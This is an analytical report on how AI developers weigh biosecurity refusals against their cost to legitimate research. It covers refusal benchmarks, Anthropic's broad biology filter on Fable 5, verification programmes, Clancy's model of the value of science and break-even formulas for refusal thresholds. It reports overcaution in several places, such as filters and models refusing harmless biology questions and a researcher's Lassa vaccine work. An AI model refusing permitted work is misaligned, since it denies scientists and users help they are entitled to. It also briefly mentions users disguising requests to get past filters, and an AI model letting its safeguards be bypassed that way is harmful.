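Part of the difference is that SecureBio asked single questions, while Wintermute and colleagues set multi-step tasks. They also disagree about which refusals are mistakes. SecureBio reserves some dual-use methods for verified researchers, so refusing those doesn't lower a model's helpfulness score. Wintermute and colleagues class some work of that kind as routine. Any count of mistaken refusals therefore depends on how such work is classified.

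A model can also refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. While SecureBio was finishing its evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the dangerous questions, and its answers to the harmless ones didn't suffer. In LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, a version of Grok released in August 2026 earned the best combined score the company had measured on BioSecBench-Refusal. The reverse can happen too. On Brkic and colleagues' measure of how well refusals separate risky prompts from harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors without detecting more of the risky prompts.

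Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) comes closest to showing how often real users are refused, which benchmarks don't measure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly harmless. In August 2026 it rewrote the filter's rules, which in its own testing cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Outsiders can't work out how many requests that is without the starting rate. The rate might have fallen from 20% to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%.

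Anthropic started with such a broad filter because refining it first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone. Anyone estimating what biologists lost because of the filter would also have to count what other users gained from the earlier release.

### Where blocked researchers go

When a question triggers Fable 5's filter, Claude Opus 5 answers it instead. The loss is the difference between the two models' answers, which is probably small for a question about a blood test but is larger for virology, toxicology and molecular design. In August, requests in those fields still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, some users also had sessions stop partway through a task.

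AI companies have begun to loosen their filters for people they have checked. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, and offered it only to "qualified customers", according to a *Time* article that Currier (2026) quotes. A large laboratory that joins one of these programmes may lose very little. Students, small companies and scientists in countries that an AI company doesn't serve are less likely to get in. To estimate the remaining loss, a developer would need to know how many people apply, how long they wait and how many it turns away.

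Other researchers use a different model. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a scientist answering the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines describes how ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and held back. DeepSeek, a Chinese system, helped, and the scientist now has vaccine designs ready for laboratory testing. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether the designs will work or whether the other two models would have produced better ones.

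SecureBio estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Even the strictest open-weight model refused fewer than half of SecureBio's dangerous questions. Scientists can also use specialised software, which still beats large general-purpose models on some tasks, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). For many blocked researchers, the loss may therefore be the newest model's advantage over one a few months older, plus the trouble of switching.

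People planning an attack can switch too. The easier it is to find a substitute, the less a filter hinders researchers and the less protection it provides. But under a verification programme, a scientist can pass a check that an attacker would fail. Even so, a developer can't always tell afterwards whether it blocked the right person. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic doesn't know whether the researchers it cut off this year for disguising their work were trying to develop a pathogen.

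### What an answer is worth

Few people have measured how much AI speeds up biology in practice. Brkic and colleagues cite one clear figure, from a laboratory run by GPT-5 that tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds of experiments and cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40%. People only prepared the reagents and handled supplies. The saving is impressive, but it covers one process and doesn't show how much sooner a medicine would reach patients, or how much value is lost when a model blocks another thousand questions.

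Investors expect much more. *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)*, a newsletter, reports that a deal between the drug company Lilly and the AI company Profluent includes $2.25 billion in milestone payments, which normally depend on later success. The deal covers AI-designed enzymes, so it is weak evidence about chatbots, and the price reflects what the companies hope will happen.

The laboratory trial of novices found no significant benefit from AI. If that is evidence that chatbots add little to an attacker's skill, it is also evidence that beginners at the bench lose very little when a model refuses to help. Trained biologists may gain much more from AI, but the trial didn't include any.

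### The value of a year of science

An analyst who has no estimate of a single answer's value could start from the value of science as a whole. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates this value and asks whether faster science is still desirable if some discoveries will help people start epidemics. He was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds science.

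Clancy's simplest version is about a parent who can pause science for one year. This would delay by a year the date at which small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses, and from that date on everyone would face an extra yearly chance of death, *d*. With the pause, the child lives through one fewer dangerous year. If the child dies young, the grandchild is never born, so going ahead with science costs 2*d* lifetimes. In return, the grandchild gets a life that is better by 0.125% through higher income and by 0.261% through better health. Science is worth having as long as

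2*d* < 0.125% + 0.261%,

which puts the break-even value of *d* at about 0.2% a year.

Clancy gets the income figure by assuming that a year of science makes everyone 0.25% richer from then on. He values a healthy year of life as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people, so 0.25% more income improves a year by 0.125%. For the health figure, he credits science with 56% of the 0.338 years that world life expectancy has been gaining annually. This gives 0.19 years, or 0.261% of a 73-year life.

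Clancy's full model covers the whole world and assumes that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person. The benefits therefore arrive about 74 years later, while an engineered virus could spread around the world within weeks or months. The model also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends no longer apply. In the version Clancy prefers, a dollar spent on science does roughly 60 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000. A simpler version, which Clancy trusts less, gives about 300 times, mostly because it lets small improvements in health enlarge the population forever.

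### The tournament forecasts

To estimate the danger, Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists, debated threats to humanity and revised their forecasts. His biological estimates rely on up to 89 superforecasters and only 14 biosecurity experts.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
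| The same by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Clancy's estimate of the added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Deaths per year at today's population (this reference's arithmetic) | 170,000 | 3.1 million |
| Value of a dollar of science, compared with giving it to someone on $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |

The forecasters estimated the probability of a pandemic, and Clancy had to convert it into a yearly death rate. He assumed, for example, that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that the dangerous period would start in about 2038.

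In his preferred version, science stops being worthwhile when the added risk of death reaches about 0.13% a year, or 10.6 million deaths, close to the toll of Covid-19 in 2021 repeated every year. That threshold is more than 60 times the superforecasters' figure, more than three times the experts', and almost 900 times Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year from lone attackers with AI. But this weighs Righetti's estimate against the benefits of all science, and an AI developer isn't choosing whether to stop science.

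The result can change once human extinction is possible, because the loss then includes everything that would have happened afterwards. Under the experts' forecasts, pausing science is better if the long-run future is worth more than about 95 years of the world's present wellbeing. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is about 19,000 years. Clancy calculates that these values correspond to discount rates of 1.4% a year for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. Many people would reject a rate as high as 1.4% for future lives, so the result depends heavily on which group's forecasts are used.

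Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, 14 times as high as the least worried did, which looks like general pessimism. He also cites a 2014 study in which experts' forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022 added up to 2.75 at the midpoint, while about one attack happened. This last argument is weak, because even if 2.75 had been exactly right, there would still have been about a 24% chance of one attack or none.

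### What carries over to a refusal threshold

Clancy focuses on biology partly because companies outside academia drive progress in AI. Some of his conclusions would reverse if we applied them to AI models. In one scenario, the dangerous discoveries are already in print and AI will eventually make them usable. Pausing science would then achieve nothing, so the returns to science are always positive. But a filter on an AI model acts on the step that is still missing, which is making those discoveries usable. The scenario most favorable to funding science is therefore also one of the strongest cases for filtering AI.

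Clancy also recommends separate policies for speeding up science and for reducing risk. A narrow filter fits that advice better than a general slowdown, since it is meant to block a small amount of dangerous help and leave the rest alone.

Suppose biology makes up 40% of science, AI speeds biology up by 10%, a filter blocks 5% of that help, and researchers find no substitute for 30% of what it blocks. AI then adds 4% to a year's science, or about 15 days, and the filter removes 0.06% of a year's science, or about five hours. By Clancy's health estimates, five hours of science is worth about an hour of life to the average person. Across eight billion people, that comes to about 900,000 years of life, or roughly 200,000 after discounting at his rate of 2% a year for 74 years.

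All four inputs are invented, and the result would change by a factor of ten if the filter blocked 0.5% instead of 5%. The example shows that a tiny delay to research can be a large loss when billions of people share it, but developers can't use it to choose between two filters. Work near a refusal threshold also differs from average science because it includes some of the most dangerous research and some of the most useful for preventing epidemics.

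Clancy's multiplier also relies on a scale that values a healthy year at $100,000 for someone who earns $50,000, so a death that takes away 30 healthy years is valued at about $3 million. A developer that multiplies lost research spending by 60 should value deaths on the same scale, rather than at the $14.1 million that the US health department uses.

The evidence doesn't support a dollar estimate of the cost of refusals. Wintermute and colleagues measured refusals but didn't estimate their cost, and concluded that developers don't agree on how much research value to trade for safety. Anthropic reported how much its filter had improved but not how many legitimate requests it blocks. Clancy estimated the value of a dollar spent on science, but it is unknown how many dollars refusals waste. For now, a developer could defend a count of blocked legitimate requests and an estimate of the hours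 users lost, with a wide range for both, but any single dollar total would mostly reflect guesses about the value of an answer.

### Work that reduces the risk itself

Some of the research that filters block, such as the Lassa vaccine, would save people from epidemics. Another example is a prompt in Brkic and colleagues' highest-risk group that asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Many antitoxins work that way, yet a model improves its score by refusing the request.

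AI may also help detect and respond to outbreaks. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* tests how well agents analyse genetic data for tracking pathogens. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues say agents could speed up the interpretation of data needed for countermeasures. Both benchmarks test ability, so they don't show how many days sooner a vaccine would be ready.

A developer should measure the harm from refusing legitimate biology in deaths, so that it can be compared with the deaths a filter prevents. The count should include deaths from natural epidemics, which better vaccines would reduce but a misuse filter would not. The superforecasters in Clancy's source put the annual chance of a non-engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity at about 0.06% between 2030 and 2050. If such a pandemic killed 2% of the world, the expected toll would be about 97,000 deaths a year. Refusals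 that delayed vaccines enough to raise that toll by 1% would therefore cause almost 1,000 more deaths a year, or about 3,400 using the experts' forecast (this reference's arithmetic).

Research that lowers the risk made little difference in Clancy's model, though he had expected it to matter a lot. He assumed a year of better science would make engineered epidemics 0.26% less deadly, the same proportion by which it reduces ordinary mortality. Even with the experts' forecasts, this raised the value of science by only 6%. He thinks the true effect could be larger, because scientists respond quickly to a crisis. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers were about Covid-19.

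Refusing vaccine researchers would therefore do much more harm once an outbreak began, and a threshold that made sense before the outbreak could become too strict. A developer with a working verification programme could loosen its filter for vaccine teams within days. A developer without one would have to either keep the filter strict for those teams or loosen it for everyone.

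## How could harm and benefit be combined into a refusal threshold?

Loosening a filter for vaccine teams during an outbreak makes sense if the work they would otherwise lose is worth more than the risk their access adds. A developer could set its ordinary threshold by the same comparison, refusing one more type of request as long as

*s* × Δ*p* × *D* × *V* > *B*.

The left side is the expected harm that refusing prevents in a year, in dollars, and the right side is what refusing costs.

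- Δ*p* is how far the yearly probability of an epidemic would fall if no AI model gave this kind of help.
- *s* is the share of that fall that one developer's refusals achieve while other models remain available.
- *D* is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic.
- *V* is the dollar value of preventing one death.
- *B* is the yearly value of the legitimate work that refusals prevent or delay, plus the cost of running the filter.

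If refusals delay a vaccine, each resulting death counts toward *B* at the same value *V*. The developer should first refuse the types of request where refusing prevents the most harm per dollar of lost work. These are not always the most dangerous types, because a very dangerous one may also be very useful to medicine.

Counting future generations in *D* would outweigh everything else, as it did in the calculations about extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on counting them. They say an argument that rests on future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. The examples below count only people alive today.

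### A break-even point from the panel's forecasts

Forecasts collected by Williams and colleagues provide a value for Δ*p*, though it is for a package of safeguards. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert forecast of yearly risk was 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them, a difference of 0.85 percentage points.

The panel forecast only whether an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, so *D* has to come from somewhere else. The lowest possible value is 100,000. Righetti's central value for attacks by lone actors is 2.5 million. With the lower one,

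0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 deaths prevented per year, and 850 × $8.75 million ≈ $7.4 billion.

The table repeats this for both death tolls, at the price Righetti chose and at the lowest on his list.

| | 100,000 deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 850 | 21,250 |
| Value at $8.75 million per death | $7.4 billion | $186 billion |
| Value at $1.3 million per death | $1.1 billion | $28 billion |
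| One developer's tenth, at $8.75 million | $0.74 billion | $18.6 billion |
| One developer's tenth, at $1.3 million | $0.11 billion | $2.8 billion |

Each dollar figure is a break-even point. For example, under the assumptions in the $7.4 billion cell, the full package is worth having if it costs the world less than that each year in lost research, money and inconvenience. The highest break-even point for the full package is about 170 times the lowest, because the death toll varies by a factor of 25 and the dollar value placed on each death varies by a factor of about 7.

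In the invented example of 100,000 blocked requests, the average loss was $58 per request, counting only what the user loses. At that rate, the package would break even at 128 million blocked requests a year in the $7.4 billion case. If every blocked request were scientific work with Clancy's multiplier of 60, each would cost $3,480. If each death were also valued at the $3 million that his scale implies, the 850 deaths would be worth $2.6 billion, and the package would break even at about 730,000 blocked requests a year. The break-even number therefore falls by a factor of 175 when *B* includes the benefits of research to everyone else and deaths are valued on Clancy's scale.

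The 1.25% also assumes conditions that, as far as anyone has measured, don't yet exist. In Active Site's trial, only about one in twenty novices with AI completed the core tasks. FRI's later forecasters expected a risk of 0.7% if a quarter of novices succeeded with AI's help. Reducing that risk to the 0.3% baseline would prevent 400 deaths a year at the lower death toll, a benefit worth $3.5 billion, about half as much as in the original example.

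### Dividing the credit

Refusals account for only part of the 0.85 points, because the package also includes closed models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. Their share depends on how the safeguards interact.

Suppose that measures on AI models and measures on DNA orders are equally effective and work independently. Together they reduce the AI-related risk from 0.95 points above the baseline to 0.1, leaving about 10.5% of it, so each alone would leave about a third (0.324² ≈ 0.105). If nobody screens DNA orders, the measures on AI models remove 0.64 points, which is worth $5.6 billion at 100,000 deaths per epidemic. If screening is already in place, they remove only 0.21 points, worth $1.8 billion.

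Other safeguards work only in combination. A filter on a closed model achieves little if an attacker can download an equally good model without one, and forbidding downloads achieves little if the closed model answers anyway. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes when the second safeguard is added, whichever one that is. Crediting refusals with a fixed fraction of the total benefit can't represent both kinds of interaction, so a forecaster estimating what refusals add would have to say which other safeguards are in force.

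The package could also include more measures, and each one that overlaps with refusals would reduce the protection that refusals add. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends filters on specialised biology models, enforcement of existing protections on materials and equipment, better outbreak detection and tracing, and checks of audit logs before anyone makes DNA to order. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), an August 2026 report from RAND, an American research organisation, sets out nine strategies that governments, scientists, public health agencies and technology companies would need to carry out.

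### One developer among several

The value of one tenth in the table is a placeholder for *s*. To estimate *s*, a developer could multiply the share of would-be attackers who would turn to its model by the share of those who would find no adequate substitute. If 30% would use the model and a third of them would find no adequate substitute, *s* is 10%. *B* also has to allow for users switching to substitutes, because a developer that applies *s* to the harm but counts every blocked request as a full loss of benefit will set its threshold too loosely.

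The share *s* also falls over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models people and organisations that weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of getting it. After a leading company demonstrates a capability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more people have a reason to acquire it. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which gives a rough timescale. If *s* is 80% for a new model's first four months and 10% afterwards, it averages 33% over the first year and 10% over the second. A strict filter could therefore pass the test at launch and fail it a year later, because refusing would protect fewer people.

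The rule can lead to a worse outcome when developers apply it separately. Suppose that ten companies offer equally capable models, that refusing would cost each company's users $300 million a year if they could not switch to another model, and that an attacker needs only one model that answers. If all ten refuse, they prevent $7.4 billion of harm at a cost of $3 billion. But if nine answer, the tenth company's refusals prevent almost nothing and still put its users to the trouble of switching, so under the rule it should answer. If nine refuse, the tenth company's refusals prevent the full $7.4 billion, so it should refuse. Whether all ten answer or all ten refuse, no company would change its choice alone, but all refusing is $4.4 billion better.

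Giving each company a tenth of the credit, or $740 million, would correctly lead all ten to refuse here, but a tenth isn't what any of them would achieve alone in either situation. A shared minimum, set by agreement or by law, would solve the problem more directly. Setting it would still require an estimate, and Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too thin for a numerical minimum. A single company could also undo the agreement by releasing an equally capable model for download without a filter.

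### One type of request at a time

A filter can pass the test as a whole and still be too strict. The next example uses the three sets of questions from BioTIER. All its numbers are invented except the 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and the $8.75 million per death. The second column already accounts for other models.

| Type of request | Yearly probability removed by refusing | Deaths prevented per year | Value | Legitimate work lost |
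|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 100 in a million | 250 | $2,190 million | $100 million |
| Dual-use methods | 10 in a million | 25 | $219 million | $400 million |
| Everything else | 0.1 in a million | 0.25 | $2 million | $3,000 million |

Refusing the first two types, narrow topics and dual-use methods, prevents $2.4 billion of harm and loses $500 million of work. Nearly all of the benefit comes from refusing the narrow topics. Refusing dual-use methods as well makes the world $181 million worse off than refusing the narrow topics alone.

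Applying different rules to different users can help more than changing which topics are refused. If the developer refuses dual-use methods only to people it hasn't verified, it might prevent 20 of the 25 deaths and lose $80 million of work. That costs $4 million per death prevented, which is acceptable under a threshold of $8.75 million but not under one of $1.3 million. Refusing verified scientists as well would prevent the other five deaths at a cost of $64 million each.

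No published estimate is detailed enough to fill in the second column. The panel's package removed a risk of 8,500 in a million, 850 times the figure that decides the case of dual-use methods. Righetti compared the world with and without a whole AI capability. Refusal benchmarks count how many hazardous tasks a model declines, but they don't measure how much risk each refusal removes.

Righetti's model does at least show how small the relevant effects are. In his scenario with AI, each percentage point of laboratory success among the world's 20 million STEM graduates adds about 0.004 attacks a year and a 0.08% chance of an epidemic, which amounts to almost 2,000 expected deaths, or $17 billion. Refusing dual-use methods would therefore break even if it lowered the graduates' success rate by about 0.02 percentage points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting even a one-point fall, from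 11% to 10%, a trial would need about 15,000 people in each group, compared with the 77 people who had AI in Active Site's trial.

If Righetti's numbers are right, developers should almost certainly refuse to give unverified users any type of help that a trial can show makes novices more successful. If attackers try a hundred times less often than he assumes, refusal has to lower their success rate by more than two percentage points to break even, and the same trial result might not justify refusing.

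The deaths prevented by refusing each request type also can't simply be added together. If an attacker needs two answers and can't get either elsewhere, refusing one prevents as many deaths as refusing both, so the developer should refuse the one that researchers need less. A table like the one above would count the same prevented deaths twice.

### Charging for the risk

*B* is usually the hardest term to estimate, and one proposal does without it. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) argue that the risks of laboratory work that might start a pandemic are easier to quantify than its benefits. An accident has to go through a series of steps to cause a pandemic, and an analyst can estimate the probability of each from laboratory records and models of how disease spreads. With research, even the possible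 results are unknown beforehand. The risk of deliberate misuse is harder to quantify than the risk of an accident, but easier than the benefits of research.

In the state-led version of their proposal, a central body estimates the expected harm from a category of work and converts it into money using the value of a statistical life. A laboratory that wants to do the work pays that sum and includes it in its grant application. Suppose a $1 million project has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. The expected toll is a quarter of a death, or about $2.2 million, so reviewers would treat it as a $3.2 million project and ask whether its science is better than other work they could fund for that amount. Scientists still judge scientific merit, but the risk assessment is left to risk specialists.

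At present, the people who decide to take a risk seldom pay for the damage it causes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, caused by poorly maintained drainage. Prosecutors couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, so governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

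The proposal needs some changes before it would suit a chatbot. If a regulator charged users for dual-use answers, and the $219 million of expected harm were spread over 10 million answers a year, each answer would cost about $22. Someone planning an attack would happily pay $22, and the charge would mostly drive away students. It would work better to charge the developer according to whom it serves:

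| Developer's choice for dual-use methods | Charge | Legitimate work lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | $219 million | $0 | $219 million |
| Answer verified users only | $44 million | $80 million | $124 million |
| Refuse everyone | $0 | $400 million | $400 million |

Verified access has the lowest total, and the regulator needs to know only the first column to set the charge. But a company weighs the charge against its revenue, which may be far less than the value of the research. If verified scientists pay it $24 million a year for this kind of help, the company will refuse everyone rather than pay $44 million, and the public will lose $320 million of research to avoid $44 million of harm. This is less of a problem in the original proposal, because grant reviewers already consider what a project offers society. For AI companies, a regulator would also have to subsidise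 the benefits, and so would have to estimate them too.

The charge still depends on Δ*p*. To limit the paperwork, Farquhar and colleagues suggest pricing broad categories of similar work, which would make the regulator's estimates about as coarse as existing ones. They warn that charging only in some countries could push research towards those with weaker oversight, though they expect many scientists to prefer staying at top laboratories. That preference would do less to prevent the shift with AI, since a biologist can switch chatbots without leaving their job.

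### Insuring against it

The market-led version makes whoever takes the risk legally liable for the damage and requires them to buy insurance, so insurers set the price. Insurers lose money if they charge too little, so they have a reason to estimate the risk well. They might also charge lower premiums to developers with better filters.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that insurance suits accidents better than misuse. If a terrorist used information from a published paper, working out who was liable would take a long legal dispute. The dispute would take even longer if the attacker had used three chatbots, a textbook and a search engine. The researchers therefore think a central charge handles misuse better, because nobody has to trace the harm afterwards.

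The other difficulty is the size of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American nuclear plant operators liable without proof of negligence and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. The industry must now also share more than $10 billion of costs beyond that insurance. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would do about $22 trillion of damage at $8.75 million per death, around 2,200 times that $10 billion. If liability were capped at $10 billion, a developer whose model added a 100-in-a-million yearly risk of such an epidemic would face about $1 million a year in expected claims, while the expected harm would be $2.2 billion a year. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a cap is unavoidable, because no insurer could survive a global pandemic, and say that regulators must then manage the most extreme risks. The United States faced a similar gap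 after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and combined private insurance with federal support for catastrophic losses. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that arrangement as a possible model for AI.

Both versions could also discourage honesty. If a developer must pay more whenever it reports that users got around its filter, it has a reason to stop looking for such failures. Farquhar and colleagues suggest leaving recent accidents out of the price, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of them. The price would be slower to reflect what the developer has learned, but the public would hear about the failures.

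### Asking what would have to be true

A developer can also run the rule backwards. Instead of estimating how much risk a refusal removes, it can calculate how much the refusal would have to remove to be worth its cost:

Δ*p* needed = *B* ÷ (*s* × *D* × *V*).

For the dual-use methods above, with *B* at $400 million and *s* at a tenth, the threshold is 183 in a million at $8.75 million per death, or about 2% of what the panel credited to the whole package. At $1.3 million per death, it is 1,230 in a million, or 14%. If blocking these methods everywhere would account for less than 2% of the package's effect, refusing isn't worth its cost at either value. If it would account for more than 14%, refusing is worth it at both. People who agree on that share need to settle on a value per death only if the share is between 2% and 14%.

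In October 2025, RAND published a report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. It appears to be *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by Jackson and Frelinger. Jackson says they used comparisons with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct scenarios that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. One useful comparison is the faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike released in 2024, which crashed computers around the world and cost about $13 billion.

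Suppose a safeguard costs $130 million a year. Against accidents the size of CrowdStrike's, it pays for itself by preventing one every 100 years, and experience with software failures gives some idea of whether that is realistic. Against an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, it pays for itself by preventing one every 168,000 years. Nobody can show that a biology filter prevents fewer than that, so almost any filter would pass this test. Break-even calculations like these are most useful where history offers comparisons, and there are none for epidemics started with AI's help.

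When a possible loss is very large, it can be too easy to forget to ask whether a safeguard works. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies a value of $10 million per life to catastrophic risk from AI in general. Avoiding a 1% chance of death would then be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head, so spending 5% of output a year for two decades could be reasonable. The 1% is ten times the largest risk for which the EPA uses its own value per life, so the $100,000 is an extrapolation. The result also depends on how well the spending works. According to Quality Digest, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and in about a third of them the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending would not reduce it. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that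 he couldn't give an exact figure for the best amount, but that it was far above current spending.

A filter that attackers can easily avoid is a developer's equivalent of ineffective spending. Comparing safeguards by their cost per death prevented exposes such filters and does not require a value of a statistical life. In the invented example, refusing the narrow topics costs $400,000 per death prevented, refusing dual-use methods to unverified users costs $4 million, and refusing them to verified scientists as well costs $64 million. If better screening of DNA orders could prevent deaths for $1 million each, the developer would do more good by helping to pay for it than by extending its filter beyond the narrow topics. This would hold even if every risk estimate were ten times too high, because the safeguards would stay in the same order.

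## Do AI developers and governments set thresholds this way?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on when a model becomes dangerous enough in biology to need extra safeguards. None of the three states a maximum acceptable yearly probability of an epidemic or a monetary value for a death. The companies use capability thresholds instead. They test whether a model might have reached one, promise extra safeguards if so, and judge for themselves whether those safeguards are good enough. Anthropic describes such promises as "if-then" commitments. Most other developers with a policy take the same approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, and every policy METR studied for the first edition used capability thresholds.

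### Three policies compared

The table covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main biological level | Model meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
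| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated at this level | A world without generative AI |
| Test for safeguards | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A "strong argument" that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Remaining risk is at "an acceptable level" |
| Stated probability | None | None | None |
| Benefits | Not part of the test | A "risk-benefit determination" in regular reports | "balancing safety with innovation" |

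OpenAI is the most specific about severity, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, described the human toll only as "many individuals". But a risk threshold also needs a likelihood, which OpenAI doesn't give. Righetti's scenario meets the definition, as would any epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, whether people expected one every century or every million years.

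OpenAI also has a higher biological level, "Critical", for models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the work without human help. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model the company had placed at a Critical level, because of cybersecurity, not biology.

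These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on its way. OpenAI had already disbanded the team that assessed the most serious risks and divided its biological work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). In November it published safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, use inside the company and public release (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). One safeguard stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That limit is much easier to check than an estimate of the probability of an epidemic.

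Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, call its two biological levels CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is the level in the table. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to replace the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop novel weapons capable of at least as much damage as Covid-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In June 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. It had revised the CB-2 definition two weeks earlier to "better track the threat model of concern". If the definition included a probability, outsiders could tell whether the revision had made the limit stricter or looser.

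Since version 3 of its policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one it must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain "whether, and if so why" the benefits justify it. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a published cost-benefit analysis. However, Anthropic doesn't have to quantify the risks or benefits, so it can meet the requirement with a reasoned argument. The chief executive and one other officer approve the report. Outside review is required only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it, or if the report covers models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits important information.

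### Acting on "cannot rule out"

In practice, the three companies added biological safeguards because they couldn't show that a model was safe without them. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped fixed tests and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so a model with unclear results would get the stricter safeguards. Claude Opus 4 got them in May 2025 because its knowledge of biology had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out a crossing, as it had with earlier models. The company had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also argued that acting early would let it improve the safeguards and make them less inconvenient for users before they became essential.

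In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the company's "High" biological level (Fortune, 2025). A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software for its users, as having reached that level. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. It took the same approach to cybersecurity in 2026 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

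"Cannot rule out" could describe a 2% or a 60% chance that a model has the dangerous capability, and the difference matters in a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose that safeguards on one model cost $100 million a year, including lost research, and prevent $740 million of harm if the model has the capability. The $740 million is the figure for one developer's tenth of the panel's package at 100,000 deaths per epidemic. The safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the model has the capability is above 13.5%, or above 0.5% if each epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. The precaution is therefore easy to defend for anyone who expects a large death toll, but harder for someone who expects a small one and thinks the capability unlikely.

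The cost of safeguards depends on what they block, and deciding that a model may have reached a capability threshold doesn't settle that. Anthropic promises filters with exemptions for trusted users at CB-1, and the same protection over a wider set of uses at CB-2, but it leaves open which virology questions a model should refuse. Companies can measure some of the costs. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, although the company introduced it mainly because of cybersecurity and misbehaving agents.

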